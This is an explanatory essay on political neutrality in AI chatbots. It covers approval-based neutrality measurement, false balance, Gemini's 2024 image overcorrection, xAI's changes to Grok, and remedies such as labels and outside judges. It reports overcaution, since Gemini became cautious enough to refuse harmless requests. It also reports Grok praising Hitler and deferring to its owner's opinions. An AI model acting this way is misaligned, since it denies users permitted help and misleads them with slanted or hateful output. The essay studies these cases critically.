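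Every target is political in the sense that it relies on some value. This is worrying only if "political" also means that the target favours one side, and the argument doesn't establish that.

Some targets fail for other reasons. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, considers training a chatbot to have no effect on how people vote. A developer could measure how conversations change voting intentions and train the model until the change was zero. But good arguments sometimes change people's minds, so the model would have to hide them, or even lie. Stray also rejects "objectivity" as a target because a writer can mislead people by stating only true facts and leaving out inconvenient ones. Training a model to be truthful may not make it politically neutral either, since the reward models that Fulay and colleagues trained only to recognise true statements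 mostly leaned left.

### Improvement without perfect neutrality

Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and propose eight ways developers can still approximate it. In a single answer, a chatbot can refuse, give related information without answering the question, present all reasonable views, or label its answer as biased. Across all its answers, it can treat every user alike, mirror each user's politics, or come with a description of its leanings. The eighth option is a market of chatbots with different leanings.

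Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, propose a way to measure how close an answer comes to neutrality. They agree that a chatbot probably can't avoid taking a view on a controversial question unless it refuses to answer. So they start from the purpose of neutrality, which they take to be keeping the trust of people on both sides. The best answer is then the one both sides approve of equally, at the highest level possible.

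To find it, they first discard any answer that another answer beats with one side without doing worse with the other. Among the answers that remain, they pick the one with the smallest gap in approval:

gap = | approval on one side − approval on the other |

They tested this with 7,434 Americans and 20 disputes over values, including abortion and gun control. The questions came from Reddit posts, some neutral and some angry. Five models answered each question normally. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced one, with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. Participants read four answers each, without knowing which model had written them, and rated how far they approved, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree):

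| Answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, written for conservatives | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, written for liberals | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, normal | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, normal | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, normal | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, normal | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, normal | 0.60 | 0.61 |

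Grok's normal answers were almost perfectly even, but both sides liked the balanced ones better, so switching to those would be an improvement that doesn't require choosing between the sides. Switching Gemini to balanced answers would please conservatives more without making liberals like the answers less on average. For GPT-5.4, conservatives would gain 0.08 and liberals would lose 0.03. Somebody has to judge whether that trade is worthwhile, but that is a much smaller judgement than deciding who is right about abortion.

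This is good evidence against the idea that correction merely replaces one bias with another. But a score of 0.68 falls just short of "agree", so people found the balanced answers acceptable rather than excellent. The averages also hide large differences between issues. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the one written for their side. On moving police funding to social services, liberals' approval was 14% lower. One participant objected to a balanced answer on school vouchers for including the other side at all, saying "There are not two sides of this coin".

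### False balance

Rewarding a model for presenting both sides can teach it to do so even on questions where the evidence supports only one side. Whether presenting both sides creates a false balance depends on the question.

Hawaii's records establish that Barack Obama was born in Honolulu. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) illustrates false balance by quoting a commentator who accepted that Obama was born in Hawaii but added that it was fine for others to keep questioning it. A chatbot answer with one paragraph for Hawaii and one for Kenya would pass a crude test of balance but mislead the reader. The chatbot should say that he was born in Honolulu, and it can explain how the rumour spread if the user asks about the controversy.

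The dispute over whether abortion should be legal is about values. Facts such as how many women travel to another state after a ban are relevant, but people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about how to weigh a fetus's life against a woman's control over her body. An answer that presents both sides is therefore not an example of false balance.

Some questions combine the two. Stray asked a small Llama model whether the war in Gaza was a genocide, and generated three answers. The first was that it was not, the second was that the evidence might support the term, and the third gave arguments for both views. He expected the third to be the best default, which seems reasonable. But it ended with the false claim that genocide is not a standard term in international law. The 1948 Genocide Convention defines it as certain acts committed with intent to destroy, in whole or in part, a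 national, ethnic, racial or religious group.

A good answer would state the legal definition as a fact, report what is known about the conduct of the war, and give both sides' best case on whether that conduct shows the required intent. A test that checks only whether both sides appear can't distinguish this answer from the one with the false claim. Stray and colleagues expect that seeking equal approval would also push models towards accuracy, because readers would mark down misleading arguments. They haven't tested this, and they left purely factual disputes out of their study. Seeking equal approval also wouldn't correct an error that readers on both sides overlooked.

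It is also unclear whether a moral question can ever count as settled. Fisher and colleagues asked models for opinions on statements drawn from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and judged that the models should answer directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints 68.8% of the time and avoided the question another 16.7%, while GPT-4o answered directly 64.6% of the time. Someone who thinks basic rights are beyond dispute will call Claude's answers falsely balanced. The percentages are rough, since GPT-4o classified the answers, including its own, and agreement in the human checks was only 75%.

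False balance is not inevitable on questions of science. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports a test in which users expressed scepticism about science to three models. None moved towards false balance, and the Llama model used about three times as much language asserting a scientific consensus. These measures count kinds of wording, so they don't show whether the extra assertions were accurate.

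### Google's Gemini in February 2024

Image generators can reproduce the imbalances of their training data, for example by drawing most doctors as men. Google tried to prevent this when it gave its Gemini chatbot the ability to generate images of people in early 2024. Because its users live all over the world, Google tuned the feature to show a range of people when someone asked for, say, football players.

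Within three weeks, users had posted images of Black Founding Fathers, a female pope and a dark-skinned German soldier of the Nazi era. Gemini also often failed to produce pictures of white people when asked, according to Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024). Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) wrote on Google's behalf that the problems arose because the tuning had not allowed for requests that "should clearly not show a range", and because the model had become so cautious that it refused harmless requests.

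This is an unusually clear case of overcorrection, because Google explained what it had changed and nobody disputes what the Founding Fathers looked like. But it doesn't show that Google should have left the original imbalance alone. Varying people's appearance makes sense when a request leaves it open, and Google could have avoided the historical errors by limiting the correction to those requests.

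Gemini's written answers caused a separate row. The pollster Nate Silver posted its reply to a question about whether Hitler or Elon Musk's meme tweets had harmed society more. Gemini mentioned that Hitler's actions had killed millions, but concluded that it was "up to each individual to decide", according to BGR's *Social Justice Activism Has Made Google Gemini Into A Laughingstock*. Another user asked whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm, and Gemini answered that it was difficult to say. After an apparent fix, it answered that Stalin was directly responsible for millions of deaths.

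Kleinman concluded in *Why Google's 'woke' AI problem won't be an easy fix* that Google had tried to solve one bias and created another. That fits the images well. The cause of the written answers is less certain, because Raghavan's explanation covered only the images. Gemini also wasn't always evasive. When asked whether it would be acceptable to misgender Caitlyn Jenner, a well-known trans woman, if that were the only way to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, it answered that this would "never" be acceptable. A rule against taking sides can't explain both this answer and the one about Hitler, so the two may have had different causes. People also chose these screenshots because the answers were absurd, so the screenshots don't show how Gemini usually answered.

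In a 2026 test by *The Washington Post*, Gemini nearly always gave both sides. The test only recorded which sides an answer included, so it could not detect false balance. The Decoder cautioned that on some of the test's topics, right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus or human rights.

### Grok and its owner's views

In July 2025 a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to "fix that by morning". The new answer was low fertility rates, which matches Musk's position, according to WUSF (2025).

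Which threat is greatest is a matter of opinion, so xAI had no factual error to correct. It replaced one contestable opinion with another that its owner preferred, as we would expect from the general argument. An even-handed change would have had Grok list several threats that people worry about, with the reasons for each.

xAI also changed Grok's system prompt. Fortune (2025) reported on 8 July that the new instructions told Grok to assume that some information from the media was biased. Grok had recently told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", and had cited the Heritage Foundation.

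*The New York Times* measured such changes using 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The newspaper's reporters asked Grok the questions under system prompts that xAI had used at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially those on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the newspaper's findings quoted by FlowingData (2025). Later changes brought Grok closer to neutral again, according to Digital Watch's *Musk’s influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate*.

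Even an owner who wants an AI system to have a particular bias may not get it. Grok's conflicting results on the two quizzes that Brookings used are consistent with this.

On 8 July, Grok also posted antisemitic remarks on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and later apologised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reported that xAI blamed an outdated instruction in the system prompt, which it said had led Grok to mirror the tone and context of other people's posts, even extremist ones. If that is right, the posts came from imitating users and were not a direct result of moving Grok to the right. Outsiders can't check this, because xAI was changing Grok's political instructions in the same weeks. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reported that the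 newspaper's tests showed a growing conservative tendency from May onwards, and that the only interruption came just after these posts.

When users asked the next version, Grok 4, for its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes searched X for Musk's opinion first. xAI explained that the model had inferred that it should agree with the company or its owner. The Decoder (2025) reported that the revised prompt told Grok to answer from its own analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". The revision came days after Musk had promised to change an answer he disliked.

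### A centre that moves

A developer could avoid favouring an owner or a party by aiming for the midpoint between the two main parties:

midpoint = (position of the left party + position of the right party) / 2

Suppose two parties stand at 30 and 70 on immigration, on a scale from 0 (left) to 100 (right), so the midpoint is 50. If the right-wing party moves to 90, the midpoint moves to 60, and a chatbot whose answers stay at 50 now leans left by 10 points. The developer would have to change the answers because one party changed its programme. Parties could exploit this by taking more extreme positions to pull chatbots towards them.

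The midpoint also differs between countries, so the chatbots that Chalmers University of Technology placed near the middle in Sweden can look left-wing in America. For some questions, a global product can't give one answer that matches the political centre of every country. Stray cites research by Emillie de Keulenaar, who found that language models gave different answers about which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to depending on whether the question was in Armenian or Azerbaijani. Giving everyone the same answer would be more consistent, but somebody would still have to choose it.

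Neutrality can also favour existing arrangements. In *AI’s Political Architecture*, Hall warns that neutrality may suppress new ideas that challenge prevailing norms. Fisher and colleagues give a small example of how this could happen. A user asks what share of the budget should go to schools, and the chatbot avoids giving an opinion by stating that the current share is 30%. Even if the figure is accurate, the user may take it as an endorsement of that share.

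Stray and colleagues give three replies to the objection that equal approval protects the status quo. Equal approval gives a minority the same weight as the majority, which helps groups with less power. Favouring the weaker side would drive the other side to a different source. People also often disagree about which side is weaker.

The reply about minorities works only for groups large enough to count as a side. Stray thinks that a practical test might handle as few as three to five groups. In the later paper, he and his colleagues suggest a method of selecting sides that guarantees representation to any cohesive group that makes up at least this share of the population:

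minimum share = 1 / number of sides

If an answer presents five sides, a group needs 20% of the population to be sure of being included. Many reforms had less support than that when people first proposed them. Lowering the threshold would include more such proposals, but also more fringe beliefs, and would make every answer longer.

### Why correct a lean at all?

A few companies supply most of the chatbots that people use, so a lean in one popular model can reach far more readers than a slanted newspaper column. Stray describes an early 2024 experiment by Yujin Potter and colleagues, in which people talked about politics with several language models. The models weren't told to persuade anyone, but participants' support for Biden rose by up to two percentage points. As Stray notes, this doesn't prove bias, since people may have heard good arguments. The researchers had also told the models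 to include their "own subjective thoughts", which most chatbots now avoid by default. Still, leaving a model uncorrected is also a choice with political effects, and voters didn't approve the training data and ratings that produce them.

Another reason is that if conservatives come to see the main chatbots as liberal products, they may also stop trusting what the chatbots say about vaccines or election procedures. Stray and colleagues found that people who approved of an answer were more likely to trust the model and to want to use it again.

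Evidence on what users want is mixed. In Hall's study, readers of all parties rated unslanted answers highest, though they may simply have called the answers they liked unslanted. Fisher and colleagues cite research that found people prefer models that reinforce their views. The approval study helps here because it assigned answers at random and used the same model to write both the balanced and the one-sided ones. People preferred answers written for their own side, but only by about 8%, and they rated the balanced answers almost as fair. Balanced answers were also the least likely to annoy people, with 4% getting very low ratings, compared with 7% of normal answers and 14% of one-sided ones.

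On most issues, users seem to like balanced answers only slightly less than answers that take their side, so a company that cared only about pleasing each user would still have a small incentive to take that user's side.

### What the remedies cost

**Equal treatment** requires the fewest political judgements and is fairly easy to test. But it works badly when the evidence is unequal, and a model can satisfy it by refusing everyone. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) tries to avoid both problems by setting different standards for different kinds of question. A one-sided essay counts as neutral if the user asked for one, and refusing to write it counts as a failure. If a question rests on a loaded premise, the model should correct the premise without overcorrecting. On moral questions it should present the views without steering the user. The companion paper, *NewsBench* (2026),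 treats overcorrection as one sign of a lean, so a model can't score well by leaning the other way. This approach requires experts to write the rules and somebody to sort the questions. The Gaza question would be hard to sort, and much of the political dispute would shift to how questions are sorted.

**Stating the reference point** leaves the lean in place but tells users about it. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that would describe a model's economic and social leanings, its training data and the people who rated its answers, with separate labels for different countries. Such a label would be honest and would cost less than retraining, but it might not protect anyone. In the Cornell autocomplete experiments, telling people about the slant didn't reduce its effect.

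**User choice** would let people set the viewpoint they want or have the chatbot mirror their own. This respects their autonomy and suits someone who wants help preparing one side of a debate. As a default, it could leave people hearing only their own opinions. Mirroring a user who believes something false would also make the chatbot less accurate, and storing settings for each user takes resources.

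**Outside judges** address the objection that companies grade themselves. Brookings recommends a shared standard that independent evaluators can test, and more politically diverse raters during training. Hall wants the public to rate models, and outside organisations to verify what companies report about them without ruling on what is true. Public ratings are expensive to collect, and developers release new models every few months. The approval study needed thousands of people to rate 1,600 answers, and each answer still had only about 19 readers. Readers can also be poor judges of fairness. Research on the "hostile media effect" has repeatedly found that people with strong views see balanced coverage as biased against them.

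Governments could act as judges too, but they have an interest in the result. From 1949 to 1987, the US government's Fairness Doctrine required licensed broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Many people believe it led broadcasters to avoid such issues instead, much as a developer might train a chatbot to refuse political questions.

**Competing models** would remove the need to agree on a single standard. American newspapers once worked this way. In 1870, almost 90% of urban dailies that covered politics advertised their connection to a party, according to research that Hall cites. Competition balances out the bias only if the products differ and people consult more than one. So far most chatbots have leaned the same way, including some built by conservative companies.

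Before the 2026 midterms, Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT chose the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). Local politics made limited difference. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

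OpenAI objected that the researchers had used its developer interface and that the results don't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The instruction not to hedge also removed the usual safeguard. Grok's choices depended heavily on its web searches, which often turned up conservative voter guides and posts on X. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases without web access. The two models' combined recommendations were split almost evenly between the parties, but a voter who asked only one of them would nearly always have been given the same party's candidate.
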